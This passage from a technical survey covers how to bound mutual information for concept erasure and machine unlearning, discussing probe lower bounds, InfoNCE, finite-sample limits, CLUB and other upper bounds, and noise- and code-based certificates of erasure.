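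The softmax also determines the unknown factor for each vector, so labels don't require an anchor class. For the true ratio r(x,z) = p(z|x)/p(z), the sum of p(z)r(x,z) over the classes is 1, and dividing by N(x) imposes the same condition on the critic.

An error in p(z) does limited harm here. Even with the wrong class frequencies, q is a probability distribution over the classes and so a valid probe, though perhaps a worse one. The bound does require the correct H(Z), which is easy to estimate when every class has plenty of examples.

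### InfoNCE with a large batch

InfoNCE isn't part of the ordering above, because with a batch of one it is always zero, which is higher than the negative bound of a bad probe. For labels, though, InfoNCE approaches the probe's bound as the batch grows. A batch of 64 biographies contains 64 labels but only two distinct ones, so the denominator in InfoNCE is N(x) with the batch's class frequencies in place of p(z), and these frequencies converge to p(z) in larger batches.

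Using Jensen's inequality in the right direction limits how much a finite batch can cost. With the best critic, InfoNCE falls short of I(X;Z) by the average logarithm of the mean ratio in a batch. That is at most the logarithm of the average, and for K classes

shortfall ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)/B).

For gender and a batch of 64, the shortfall is at most 0.016 nats. If the vector determines the gender and the classes are equally common, it is 0.008 nats. Concepts with more classes need larger batches, even when the true value is below the cap. For 28 equally common occupations that the vector determines, the true value is 3.33 nats, well below the cap of 4.16 for a batch of 64. But a batch of that size has only two or three examples of each occupation, and the best InfoNCE value is 3.09. With a batch of 1,024, it is 3.32.

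If the label is discrete, a researcher can train a probe, whose bound has no batch-size term. InfoNCE is useful when Z is something like an image or a sentence, which has too many possible values to sum over.

### How overfitting breaks a lower bound

All these inequalities assume that the critic is fixed before the evaluation examples are drawn. If the critic is trained and evaluated on the same examples, it can fit chance patterns in them, and the estimate may exceed the true mutual information.

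A linear probe for a binary label on 768-dimensional vectors has 769 parameters, so it can fit any labeling of 769 vectors, barring special arrangements such as three points on a line. Training can then push its cross-entropy on those vectors arbitrarily close to zero. The "lower bound" calculated from them approaches H(Z), which is 0.693 nats for balanced labels, even if the labels came from coin flips.

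More data reduces the error but doesn't remove it. When the labels are independent of the vectors, a standard approximation for logistic regression gives an average gain on N training examples equal to the number of fitted weights divided by 2N. With 10,000 examples, that is about 0.04 nats, even though the true mutual information is zero. On fresh examples, the same probe scores about 0.04 nats below zero, which is a correct but useless lower bound. Larger networks can memorize far more. A perfect erasure could therefore look like a failure if the probe is scored on its training data.

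Poole and colleagues left this problem out of their comparison by assuming unlimited data. In practice, the final bound has to be computed on examples that were not used for training, early stopping or choosing among probes. Because that bound is still an average over a finite sample, it needs a margin for sampling error before it counts as a high-confidence bound.

### The information difference index

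*Machine unlearning* is meant to remove the influence of specific training examples from a trained model, for instance when someone asks for their data to be deleted. Ideally, the result is the same network that would come from training from scratch without those examples. Tests usually compare the outputs of the two networks, so they can miss information that remains in the unlearned network's inner layers.

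Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2026), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, use a method they call head distillation to demonstrate the problem. It trains only the last layer of an image classifier, so that the network never predicts the forgotten class. This took 6.2 seconds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. On a membership inference attack, which tries to tell whether an example was in the training data, its result was closer to the retrained network's than those of five published methods. Yet the earlier layers were unchanged and still held all the features the network had used to recognize the class.

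Their alternative is the *information difference index*. Let Z be 1 for examples in the set to be forgotten and 0 for the rest, and let X_ℓ be the features at layer ℓ. The index is

IDI = Σ_ℓ [I(X_ℓ^unlearned; Z) − I(X_ℓ^retrained; Z)] / Σ_ℓ [I(X_ℓ^original; Z) − I(X_ℓ^retrained; Z)].

The index is 0 if the unlearned network has the same total as the retrained one, 1 if it has the same total as the original, and negative if its total is lower than the retrained network's.

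Jeon and colleagues estimate each term with InfoNCE:

1. Freeze the network up to layer ℓ.
2. Reset the remaining layers to random weights and add a linear layer, so that they turn X_ℓ into a new vector.
3. Learn one vector for Z = 0 and another for Z = 1.
4. Use the product of the feature vector and the label vector as the critic, and train all the new parts to maximize InfoNCE.

With two label vectors, this critic is effectively a two-class softmax probe. Jeon and colleagues write that the maximum of InfoNCE equals the mutual information. Ryu and colleagues show that this is false for a finite batch. For a binary label, however, the discrepancy is small. The calculation uses only the last few blocks of layers (the last two for ResNet-18) because early layers differ little between the original and retrained networks.

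Some of the results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class with ResNet-18 were:

| Method | Index | Membership attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | 0 | 10.64 |
| Head distillation | 1.000 | 2.05 |
| SALUN | 0.936 | 0.01 |
| RL | 0.830 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.334 | 25.37 |
| COLA | 0.010 | 12.64 |
| SCRUB | −0.056 | 19.73 |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | 15.24 |

The paper's own method, COLA, pulls the features of each remaining class into a tight cluster, which forces the forgotten examples into those clusters.

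A separate experiment supports the high values. Jeon and colleagues froze each network's features and trained a new last layer on 2% of the data. The retrained network recognized at most 41% of test images from the forgotten class, while the SALUN and RL networks recognized more than 82%. Someone could therefore recover the forgotten class from those two networks with little effort, whatever the exact amount of information.

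An index of 0 means that the features carry as much information about the forgotten class as the retrained network's features do. That network never saw the class, but its features still carry some information about it because images of the class look different from the others. An attack on the retrained network's activations identified forgotten CIFAR-10 examples with a success rate of 94.9%. Zero is therefore the right target for unlearning, which aims to imitate retraining, but not for concept erasure, which aims to remove the information.

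The index also compares usable information rather than mutual information in the strict sense. If a deterministic network gives every input its own vector, as Goldfeld and colleagues argued it usually does, then the vector at any layer of all three networks determines whether the input belongs to the forgotten class. Each term then equals H(Z), which is 0.325 nats when the class makes up a tenth of the data, and the true index is 0/0. The estimates differ because the critic can use some features more easily than others.

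Networks with random weights illustrate this, with an index of −1.281 on CIFAR-10 and −2.955 on CIFAR-100. Jeon and colleagues take these values as evidence that the index works, because an untrained network has learned nothing about the forgotten class. By the argument above, though, its features probably still determine the class, which is just harder for the critic to decode from them.

A low index can therefore come from general damage to the network. For this reason, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) warn against using the index alone in the extended version of the paper. When EU-10 removed five classes from a network trained on ImageNet, its index was close to zero (−0.051), but accuracy on the remaining task fell to 65.8%, compared with 75.9% for the retrained network.

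The index subtracts one lower bound from another, so it isn't itself a bound. If the critic fits the retrained network's features better than the unlearned network's, the index comes out too low. Because the index also sums over layers, a deficit of information in one block can cancel a surplus in another.

Jeon and colleagues also compare their estimates with the accuracy of a classifier trained with cross-entropy on the same features, and the two follow similar curves. However, they plot training accuracy, and a flexible classifier can fit its training data even when there is little to learn. A stronger comparison would report each network's bound on held-out examples, in nats, for each layer.

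## How large a lower bound finite samples can support

A probe's lower bound holds for its expected score, which a test on finite data can only estimate. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that the amount of information any method can certify grows at most with the logarithm of the sample size. This limit is severe for images or sentences but makes no difference for a binary label.

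### The theorem

Let B be any procedure that turns N independent samples of two variables into a number. Suppose that, for every possible distribution of the variables, B is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for N ≥ 50, whatever distribution the samples come from,

B ≤ 2 ln N + 5 nats, with probability at least 0.96.

The theorem applies to any estimation method, including neural critics and nearest neighbors. It limits the lower bound to 23.4 nats for 10,000 samples and 32.6 nats for a million. A bound can exceed this limit only if it doesn't have to hold for every possible distribution. For instance, a bound that assumes Gaussian data can be larger, but it holds only if the data are Gaussian.

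### Why a divergence bound can't exceed ln N

McAllester and Stratos first prove a simpler result about the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(p‖q), for someone who knows p exactly but has only N samples from q. Mutual information is a divergence of this kind, with the real pairs as p and the shuffled pairs as q. The result is that if a lower bound on D(p‖q) is valid with probability 1 − δ for every p and q, then for N ≥ 2 it is at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The proof compares q with a slightly altered distribution:

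1. Mix a small share of p into q, so that q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.
2. Since q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, the ratio p/q̃ never exceeds N. Therefore D(p‖q̃) ≤ ln N, however large D(p‖q) is.
3. Drawing a sample from q̃ is like tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/N, then drawing from p on heads and from q on tails. The chance of N tails in a row is (1 − 1/N)^N, which is at least 1/4 and approaches 0.37 for large N.
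4. After N tails, every sample comes from q, so nothing in the data distinguishes q̃ from q.
5. The bound must also be valid for q̃, so it exceeds ln N with probability at most δ when the samples come from q̃. If it exceeded ln N with probability above 4δ on samples from q, the all-tails case alone would break that limit.

If p and q don't overlap, the divergence between them is infinite. But a valid lower bound from 1,000 samples still can't exceed 6.9 nats, because one in a thousand draws from q might actually come from p, and 1,000 samples would contain none of those draws more than a third of the time.

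### From divergence to mutual information

McAllester and Stratos admit that it would be odd to know the joint distribution exactly but have only samples of the separate variables. They prove the main theorem through entropy instead. The mutual information of two discrete variables is at most the entropy of either one, so a lower bound on mutual information is also a lower bound on entropy.

The proof takes a distribution with many values, keeps the kN² most likely ones, and spreads the remaining probability evenly over another kN². A sample of size N rarely contains any of the less likely values twice, so the change can't be detected from it. But the altered distribution has entropy at most ln(2kN²), and a suitable k gives the ceiling of 2 ln N + 5. Continuous variables have the same ceiling, because their mutual information is the highest value that any binning of them can reach.

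A shorter argument, which isn't in the paper, gives a slightly lower ceiling. Suppose we draw a list of N² pairs from the true distribution, then sample from the list N times at random with replacement. The mutual information of a random entry is at most ln N², or 2 ln N. More than half the time, the N draws contain no entry twice, and they are then indistinguishable from N fresh samples of the true distribution. A bound that fails at most 1% of the time on every such list can therefore exceed 2 ln N at most 2% of the time on the true distribution.

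### The error in MINE's sample complexity

The theorem contradicts an earlier claim by Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, that the number of samples MINE needs grows only polynomially. They assumed that the critic's scores f lie between −M and M, and their formula for the sample size grows as a power of M.

McAllester and Stratos found the error in the proof. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the sampling error of an average using the range of the quantity being averaged. The proof applies it to MINE's averages of f and eᶠ with a range based on M for both, although eᶠ can be as large as eᴹ. When M = 10, f spans 20 units and eᶠ spans about 22,000. With the correct range, the required sample size is exponential in M.

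The proof makes a second mistake. It shows that taking the logarithm can magnify an error by a factor of eᴹ, but omits that factor from the final step. Correcting both mistakes directly requires a sample size of order e⁴ᴹ/ε² for an accuracy of ε.

The separate proof that MINE converges with unlimited data doesn't use this step. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) describes later finite-sample error bounds for shallow networks with bounded parameters. Under those bounds, a richer network can approximate the best critic more closely but needs more data to control its estimation error.

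### Why the ceiling doesn't matter for labels

With 10,000 samples the ceiling is 23.4 nats, while a binary label carries at most 0.693 nats. Even the stricter ceiling of ln N reaches 0.693 nats with two samples, and with 28 samples it reaches 3.33 nats, the most that a label with 28 occupations can carry. The theorem therefore doesn't prevent anyone from certifying nearly all the information a representation could hold about these labels.

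The proof relies on a large divergence that comes from an event too rare to show up in the sample. This can't happen with a label, because a real pair is at most 1/p(z) times as likely as the same pair after shuffling. For a balanced binary label that factor is 2, so the best critic never needs a score above ln 2, and the exponential that ruins MINE's guarantee stays small. Consistent with this, *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) reports that neural lower bounds stay accurate with as few as 500 samples when the true mutual information is low, but fail when it is high.

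### A certificate that information remains

For a binary label, a researcher can turn any probe into a high-confidence lower bound as follows:

1. Fit the eraser and the probe, and make every choice about them, without looking at the test set.
2. Clip the probe's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so that no single example can cost more than −ln 0.01 = 4.61 nats.
3. Compute the average cross-entropy Ĉ on N independent test examples.
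4. Add a margin from Hoeffding's inequality and subtract the total from the label entropy.

The losses lie between −ln 0.99 and −ln 0.01, a range of ln 99, or 4.595. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the test set,

I(X';Z) ≥ H(Z) − Ĉ − 4.595 √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

For N = 10,000 and 99% confidence, the square root is 0.0152 and the margin is 0.070 nats. McAllester and Stratos state a two-sided version of this interval for any bounded log loss. Its margin here would be 0.075 nats, but a lower bound on the information needs only one side.

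In the equal-mean example, a logistic regression on the squared length ‖x‖² has a cross-entropy of about 0.10 nats after clipping. The certificate is then about 0.693 − 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.52 nats, while the true mutual information is 0.597 nats. After a perfect erasure, a sensible probe would have a cross-entropy close to 0.693 nats, so the certificate would be about −0.07 nats. It would be positive at most 1% of the time.

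The margin depends on the clipping as well as on the sample size:

| Test examples | Margin, clipped to 0.01–0.99 | Margin, clipped to 0.1–0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.220 | 0.105 |
| 2,400 | 0.142 | 0.068 |
| 10,000 | 0.070 | 0.033 |
| 100,000 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

Tighter clipping can increase a confident probe's log loss by up to 0.105 nats, because the probe can no longer assign the right answer more than 90% probability. But if only a weak signal remains after erasure, the probe will rarely be that confident, and tighter clipping will usually give a higher guaranteed lower bound. The researcher has to choose the clipping limits before seeing the test results. With more than two classes, clipping each probability separately could make their sum exceed 1, which would invalidate the bound. Mixing the probe's output with a small share of the uniform distribution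 avoids this.

Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses as spread out as their range permits, so its margin is often much larger than necessary. In the equal-mean example, a normal approximation based on the actual spread gives a margin of about 0.007 nats for 10,000 examples. That margin is probably close to the truth, but it isn't guaranteed for a finite sample.

The inequality also requires independent test examples. Ten sentences from one biography don't count as ten examples if the label is the person's gender.

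### The base rate

The certificate is calculated from H(Z), which depends on the class frequencies. If these are unknown, the researcher has to replace H(Z) with a lower bound and split the 1% risk of error between that bound and the cross-entropy estimate. Suppose that 53.5% of the 10,000 test examples belong to the larger class, and that each estimate gets half the risk. The class frequency is then uncertain by 1.7 percentage points, but entropy changes little near an even split, so replacing H(Z) with its lower bound only reduces the value from 0.691 to 0.688 nats. The margin on the cross-entropy rises to 0.075 nats, so the total allowance is 0.078 nats, compared with 0.070 when the frequencies are known.

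Information about rare concepts is much harder to certify. A label that applies to 2% of examples has an entropy of only 0.098 nats. Even for a probe that is always right, clipping subtracts 0.010 nats and the margin subtracts 0.070, leaving a certified lower bound of 0.018 nats. If the label's frequency must also be estimated from the same test set using Hoeffding's inequality, the lower bound is no longer positive.

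One solution is to draw equal numbers of test examples from the two classes. The label entropy is then exactly ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, and the certificate applies to a population in which the classes are equally common. A positive value still shows that the erasure is imperfect in the original population, because the two classes must have different distributions of vectors. However, it doesn't show how many nats of information about the label remain in that population.

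### Trying many probes

Researchers usually train more than one probe. If they test several on the same examples and report the best, chance alone can raise the best score. The simplest correction divides the allowed error probability δ by the number of probes m, which replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(m/δ). With 10,000 examples, the margin rises from 0.070 nats for one probe to 0.090 for 20 and 0.110 for 1,000.

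Choosing the best probe on a separate validation set and testing only that one is usually better, because the margin stays at 0.070. The correction for m probes also assumes that all m were fixed before testing began. A probe adjusted after seeing its test score needs new test examples, because it now depends on the old ones.

McAllester and Stratos also describe a *PAC-Bayesian* bound, which allows the certificate to be computed from the model's training data. The bound averages the loss over small random changes to the weights and adds a penalty that grows with the size of the weights. In their illustrative setting, it also multiplies the cross-entropy by 10/9, so 0.6 nats becomes 0.667. For a balanced binary label, which has an entropy of 0.693 nats, this would reduce the certificate from 0.093 to 0.026 nats before any penalty. Held-out data are a better choice when labels are plentiful.

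### Where the limit binds

The theorem limits the lower bound only when a concept has a huge number of values. With 10,000 samples, the ceiling is 23.4 nats, the entropy of about 15 billion equally common classes. A vocabulary of 50,000 words has an entropy of at most 10.8 nats, well under the ceiling. But most of those words would be missing from a sample of 10,000, so bounding H(Z) from below would already be difficult.

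The limit does bind when Z is a whole text. If a prompt consists of 20 tokens drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of 32,000, a vector that identifies the prompt carries about 207 nats of information about it. Certifying a lower bound that large without assumptions would require about 10⁴⁴ samples.

The same limit applies to the information between two representations. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of successive video frames, whose mutual information grows with the number of objects in the scene. A network trained to match frames often learns to represent only a few objects, because those are enough to pick out the right frame from a random batch. The paper replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far samples would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. This may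 give better representations, but the resulting value isn't an amount of information in nats.

### Difference of entropies

For these large values, McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator without a guarantee. They write the mutual information as

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

and train two models, one that predicts X alone and one that predicts X given Y. The estimate is the first model's cross-entropy minus the second's. Each cross-entropy is an upper bound on its entropy, and sampling error is modest even when the entropy is large. But subtracting one upper bound from another gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. The estimate is too high by the first model's error and too low by the second's:

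estimate − I(X;Y) = D(p(x) ‖ q(x)) − E[ D(p(x|y) ‖ q(x|y)) ].

They tested the estimator on correlated 128-dimensional Gaussians, with 128 new samples at each of 3,000 training steps. The results, in nats, include one version that used the correct Gaussian family and one that used a logistic distribution instead:

| True value | Difference of entropies (Gaussian) | Difference of entropies (logistic) | MINE | NWJ | InfoNCE |
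|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 4.19 | 4.13 | 2.57 | 1.99 | 2.73 |
| 18.41 | 18.38 | 18.42 | 9.38 | 9.25 | 4.82 |
| 106.29 | 104.18 | 104.16 | 34.56 | 50.46 | 4.85 |

McAllester and Stratos tuned every method's settings to bring its final estimate close to the true value, which is impossible when that value is unknown. The task also suited their estimator. In *A Neural Difference-of-Entropies Estimator for Mutual Information*, Ni and Lotz (2025) cubed one of the variables and found that the original estimator had a large bias. Their version uses a single network for both entropies, so that the two errors are more likely to cancel. It did better on the cubed data but still underestimated large values of mutual information.

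On real text, McAllester and Stratos estimated 120 bits of mutual information between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled articles, which should share no information, the estimate was −2.4 bits. The article models were trained on 68,348 pairs, and a distribution-free lower bound from that many samples can't exceed 39 bits. The estimate of 120 bits may be about right, but it can't be proved from that many samples without assumptions about the distribution.

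The same method can give badly wrong estimates on an erased representation. In the equal-mean example, suppose the model of each class is exactly right, while the model of all vectors together is a single Gaussian with covariance 1.1 I. By direct calculation, the estimate is 1.59 nats, more than twice the label's entropy. If the class models also use covariance 1.1 I, the estimate is zero. The true value is 0.597 nats in both cases.

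For a concept label, the probe's lower bound avoids this problem, because it doesn't require a model of the vectors.

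## Upper bounds, which a certificate of erasure needs

Certifying an erasure requires an upper bound on the mutual information. If the vectors are continuous and nothing else is known about their distribution, no method can give a useful upper bound, however large the sample. A good probe and a held-out test set are enough, however, to certify that information remains.

### Why samples can't rule out hidden information

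Suppose that a procedure U turns N labeled vectors into a number, and that for every possible distribution this number is at least I(X';Z) with probability 99% or more. Take an evenly split binary label and any distribution P in which no single vector has positive probability. P may even be the result of a perfect erasure. We can alter P so that the vector determines the label but a sample almost never reveals it:

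1. Cut the space into M cells that each hold 1/M of the probability.
2. For each cell, draw one label at random, using the class frequencies inside that cell, and keep it fixed from then on.
3. To generate an example from the altered distribution, pick a cell at random, take its fixed label, and draw a vector from the members of that class in that cell.

Under the altered distribution, the vector determines the cell and the cell determines the label, so the mutual information equals the label entropy. With 10 billion cells, the two labels are so close to equally likely that this entropy is almost certainly within a billionth of a nat of ln 2, which is about 0.693 nats.

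If the N sampled vectors all fall in different cells, each label in the sample is a fresh random draw. Averaged over the possible tables of labels, such a sample has the same distribution as one from P. The chance that at least two vectors share a cell is at most N(N − 1)/(2M), which is less than 0.5% for N = 10,000 and M = 10¹⁰.

U has to return about 0.693 or more on 99% of samples from the altered distributions, so it must also do so on at least about 98.5% of samples from P, even if P carries no information. A larger sample doesn't help, because the argument works for any N if M is large enough. The best distribution-free upper bound is therefore essentially H(Z), which can be found without looking at the vectors.

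McAllester and Stratos used a similar invisible change to show that lower bounds can't exceed about 2 ln N. The problem is much worse for upper bounds, because hidden structure can always add information. It can't remove information already measured with a probe on held-out data, so only lower bounds can be useful.

Statisticians know this asymmetry from other problems. David Donoho showed in 1988 that samples can establish a lower limit on the number of peaks in a density, but never an upper limit. In a related result from 2020, Rina Foygel Barber proved that a distribution-free confidence interval for the probability of a binary label given continuous features can't become arbitrarily short as the sample grows.

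The altered distribution isn't so far from what real networks produce. By the injectivity argument, a deterministic network's vector usually determines any label that the text determines. In that case the mutual information is H(Z), and a lower "upper bound" would be wrong. The cells also needn't be small. For a standard Gaussian in 768 dimensions, the signs of the first 34 coordinates define about 17 billion cells of equal probability, each of which extends to infinity.

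### Estimators called upper bounds

Several published estimators are called "upper bounds", and their proofs are correct, but each needs a probability density that is unknown for an ordinary representation.

The *variational marginal bound* replaces the overall distribution of one variable with any convenient distribution r. Applied to the label, it is

I(X';Z) ≤ E[ln (p(Z|X')/r(Z))].

The right-hand side exceeds the mutual information by the divergence of p(z) from r(z), which can't be negative. If r is the true class frequencies, the two sides are equal. Computing the bound requires p(z|x), the true class probabilities for every vector, which only a perfect probe could supply. If a researcher substitutes a trained probe's probabilities and uses the true class frequencies for r, the formula becomes H(Z) minus the probe's cross-entropy, which is the familiar *lower* bound.

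Exchanging the roles of X' and Z gives

I(X';Z) ≤ Σ p(z) D( p(x|z) ‖ r(x) ).

This version needs the exact density of the vectors within each class. With fitted densities, it becomes the difference-of-entropies estimate. In the equal-mean example, it gave 1.59 nats with exact class densities and a wrong pooled density, which is a valid upper bound even though it exceeds the label entropy. When the class densities were also wrong, it gave zero, which is not an upper bound.

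Poole and colleagues also give a *leave-one-out bound*, which needs no separate choice of r. For each example in a batch of B, it uses the average over the other B − 1 examples:

I(X';Z) ≤ E[ (1/B) Σᵢ ln ( p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ((1/(B − 1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ p(zᵢ|xⱼ)) ) ].

The bound holds because the other examples are independent of example i, so their average is a valid choice of r. Including example i in the average gives InfoNCE with the best critic, which is a lower bound. If p(z|x) is known, the two formulas therefore bound the true value from above and below.

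Even then, the upper bound can be useless for a label. Suppose the vector determines gender. A batch of 64 will very rarely contain exactly one woman, but when it does, the denominator for her example is zero. The expected value of the bound is therefore infinite, although the mutual information can't exceed 0.693 nats.

### CLUB

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, proposed an upper bound for training networks to reduce mutual information. It compares the log-probability of the label for real pairs with that for shuffled pairs:

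CLUB = E_real[ln p(z|x)] − E_shuffled[ln p(z|x)].

To show that this is at least I(X';Z), they subtract the mutual information and get

E_shuffled[ln p(z) − ln p(z|x)].

The logarithm is concave and p(z) is the average of p(z|x) over vectors, so this difference is nonnegative by Jensen's inequality. It is zero only if X' and Z are independent. The difference is the divergence of the shuffled pairs from the real ones, so CLUB equals the sum of the divergences in both directions.

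When the dependence is weak, the second divergence is about as large as the first. In the toy table with two values and two genders, CLUB is 0.179 nats, roughly twice the true mutual information of 0.086. An overestimate of that size would be acceptable for a certificate of erasure. When the dependence is strong, the second divergence can be very large. In the equal-mean example, a direct calculation with the exact class probabilities gives 3.2 nats, more than four times the label entropy.

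In practice p(z|x) is unknown, so Cheng and colleagues replace it with a neural network q(z|x). They state that this *variational* CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Multiplying q(z|x) by the true distribution of vectors gives a joint distribution, and the estimate is still an upper bound if the distribution of real pairs diverges from this joint distribution no more than the distribution of shuffled pairs does.

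A failed probe violates this condition. If q(z|x) equals the class frequencies for every x, it assigns the same average log-probability to real and shuffled pairs, so variational CLUB is zero whatever the true mutual information is.

For a binary label the problem goes further. Coding the classes as 0 and 1 and writing g(x) for the probe's log-odds, the formula simplifies to

variational CLUB = Cov(Z, g(X')).

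Linear erasure removes the covariance between the label and every linear function of the vector. After LEACE, every linear probe therefore gives a variational CLUB of zero, however confident its predictions. In the equal-mean example, the vector carries 0.597 nats about the label, but this "upper bound" would be zero. The covariance also depends on the scale of the log-odds. Doubling the exact classifier's log-odds raises the estimate from 3.2 to 6.4 nats, while dividing them by ten lowers it to 0.32 nats, below the true value.

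Cheng and colleagues also guarantee that if the average divergence between p(z|x) and q(z|x) is at most ε, variational CLUB is either an upper bound on the mutual information or within ε of it. They argue that a large enough neural network can make this divergence small. But that divergence is the gap between the probe's cross-entropy and H(Z|X'). A researcher would need to know H(Z|X') to verify that the gap is small, and could then calculate the mutual information directly by subtracting H(Z|X') from H(Z).

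This matters less if variational CLUB is only one term in a training objective, because anyone can test the finished network in other ways. But variational CLUB can't be the test of erasure, because an eraser trained to lower it can succeed either by removing information or by making the probe fail.

### Adding noise to bounded vectors

These bounds become useful when someone deliberately adds noise from a known distribution. Poole and colleagues mention this case for networks whose representation is a random function of the input. The same idea gives a certificate of erasure that requires no samples.

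Clip every erased vector to a length of at most R, then add independent Gaussian noise with variance s² to each coordinate. Call the result Y. Given a clipped vector x, Y is Gaussian with mean x, so its density is known exactly. In the variational marginal bound, let r be a Gaussian with the same variance and mean zero. The divergence between the two Gaussians is ‖x‖²/(2s²), which gives

I(Y;X') ≤ R²/(2s²).

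By the data-processing inequality, I(Y;Z) can't be larger. The guarantee holds for every distribution of vectors and every label, whatever the eraser did beforehand.

The noise it requires is enormous. Suppose that each of 768 coordinates has a variance of about 1, so a typical vector has length √768 = 27.7, and take that as R. The standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate then has to be:

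| Guaranteed limit on the information | Noise per coordinate |
|---|---|
| 0.693 nats | 23.5 |
| 0.1 nats | 62 |
| 0.01 nats | 196 |

With less noise than in the first row, the certified upper bound is no tighter than H(Z) for a balanced binary label. Lowering the bound to 0.01 nats takes noise 196 times as large as the coordinates.

By comparison, noise with a standard deviation of about 3.6 would reduce the information in the equal-mean example to 0.01 nats without any clipping, but only someone who knew that distribution could use that figure. The general bound must also cover cases such as two classes concentrated at opposite ends of the permitted ball, where nearly all of the extra noise is needed.

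Noise can also follow the shape of the data. Since a Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, the information is at most

½ ln det(I + Σ_X Σ_noise⁻¹),

where the two Σs are the covariance matrices of the vectors and the noise. If the vectors vary equally in only ten directions, noise confined to those directions achieves the same limit with about a seventy-seventh of the total noise variance. *PAC Privacy*, a framework that Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas published in 2023, chooses noise from sampled outputs in a similar way and gives a guarantee at a stated level of confidence.

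The main defect remains because both formulas limit the information Y carries about the whole vector. If Y carries at most 0.01 nats about the vector, it carries at most 0.01 nats about the person's occupation, although the occupation label's entropy could be as high as 3.33 nats. A useful eraser would add noise only where the genders differ, but proving that it had found every such place requires knowledge that samples can't provide.

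### Replacing vectors with a few codes

The cell construction fails if vectors repeat. Suppose an organization releases only a code C for each vector, such as the index of the nearest of 256 reference points. With 10,000 examples, each code appears about 39 times on average, so we can estimate its class frequencies from the sample.

An upper bound can then come from simple counting. Let Ĥ(Z|C) be the conditional entropy computed from the observed frequencies. Conditional entropy is a concave function of the joint distribution, so by Jensen's inequality Ĥ(Z|C) is on average no higher than the true H(Z|C). Replacing one of the N examples changes it by at most (1 + ln N)/N. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its average, then gives

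I(C;Z) ≤ H(Z) − Ĥ(Z|C) + (1 + ln N) √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that H(Z) is known and the codes were fixed before anyone drew the sample.

The first two terms are the binned estimate of mutual information, with H(Z) known instead of estimated. The binned estimate is biased upward, which made it a poor point estimate but keeps the bound valid here. The formula holds even for continuous vectors, where every vector has its own code, Ĥ(Z|C) is zero, and the bound exceeds H(Z), as the cell construction requires.

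The bound is therefore valid for any number of codes, but that number determines whether it is useful. The next table gives the bound's typical value in nats after a perfect erasure, calculated directly for a balanced binary label, equally common codes and 99% confidence. The bound never needs to exceed 0.69 nats, which is the label's entropy.

| Examples | 256 codes | 4,096 codes | 65,536 codes |
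|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 100,000 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

With a million labeled examples and a few thousand codes, a researcher could certify that at most about 0.02 nats remain. Unlike the noisy vectors, the codes could still be useful for other tasks. One of 256 codes can carry up to 5.55 nats, which is more than enough to distinguish the 28 occupations, although the codes aren't guaranteed to capture occupation.

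The certificate covers one code at a time. If an observer sees the codes of eight tokens from the same text, there are about 10¹⁹ possible combinations, and the bound for the whole sequence is again H(Z). Rounding the coordinates doesn't help, because it leaves far too many codes.

### Erasers that aim at independence

Another approach is to build an eraser whose output is independent of the label by design. The upper bound would then come from a proof about the eraser instead of an estimate from its output. Three recent methods have such proofs, but each proof relies on conditions that real representations don't satisfy or that nobody can check.

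#### Known, finite distributions

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* assumes that each class has its own finite list of possible vectors, no vector appears on two lists, and the probability of every vector is known. If the lists have the same probabilities, even in a different order, each list can be mapped one-to-one onto the same target list so that the probabilities match. The erased vector X' then has the same distribution in every class, so I(X';Z) is exactly zero.

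If the probabilities differ, the eraser has to be random. For each input it draws an output from the target list, with probabilities set so that every class ends up with the target distribution. Many such *couplings* exist, and the best one keeps as much information about the original vector as possible. Finding it is NP-hard, but a greedy algorithm comes within 0.53 bits of the lowest possible joint entropy. Choosing the best target distribution is also difficult, and the paper's method searches for one by trial. These shortcuts lose some other information, but they don't weaken the erasure, because any valid coupling to any shared target gives zero mutual information.

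Errors in the assumed probabilities do weaken it. Suppose that the eraser works from an estimate p̂(x|z) of each class's true distribution p(x|z). It would send the estimated distribution exactly to the target, but the real vectors follow p(x|z). Processing can't increase the divergence between two distributions, so combining this fact with the variational marginal bound gives

I(X';Z) ≤ Σ p(z) D( p(x|z) ‖ p̂(x|z) ).

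The remaining information is at most the average error of the estimated distributions, measured in nats. For a fixed vocabulary of word vectors with known word frequencies, that error can be zero and the certificate is genuine. For vectors of new texts, the bound is infinite if the estimate gives zero probability to a vector that can occur.

For real embeddings, the paper estimates the distributions with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump around each observed vector. Nobody knows how large the divergence is in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the proof no longer gives a numerical bound. The paper measures the remaining information with a classifier, which gives a lower bound.

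#### A separate map for each class

Saillenfest's eraser, MUtE, extends the idea to continuous vectors. Each step rotates all the vectors and then, separately for each predicted class, reshapes every coordinate to follow a standard Gaussian. With exact densities, perfect class predictions and unlimited steps, every class would end up with the same multidimensional Gaussian distribution.

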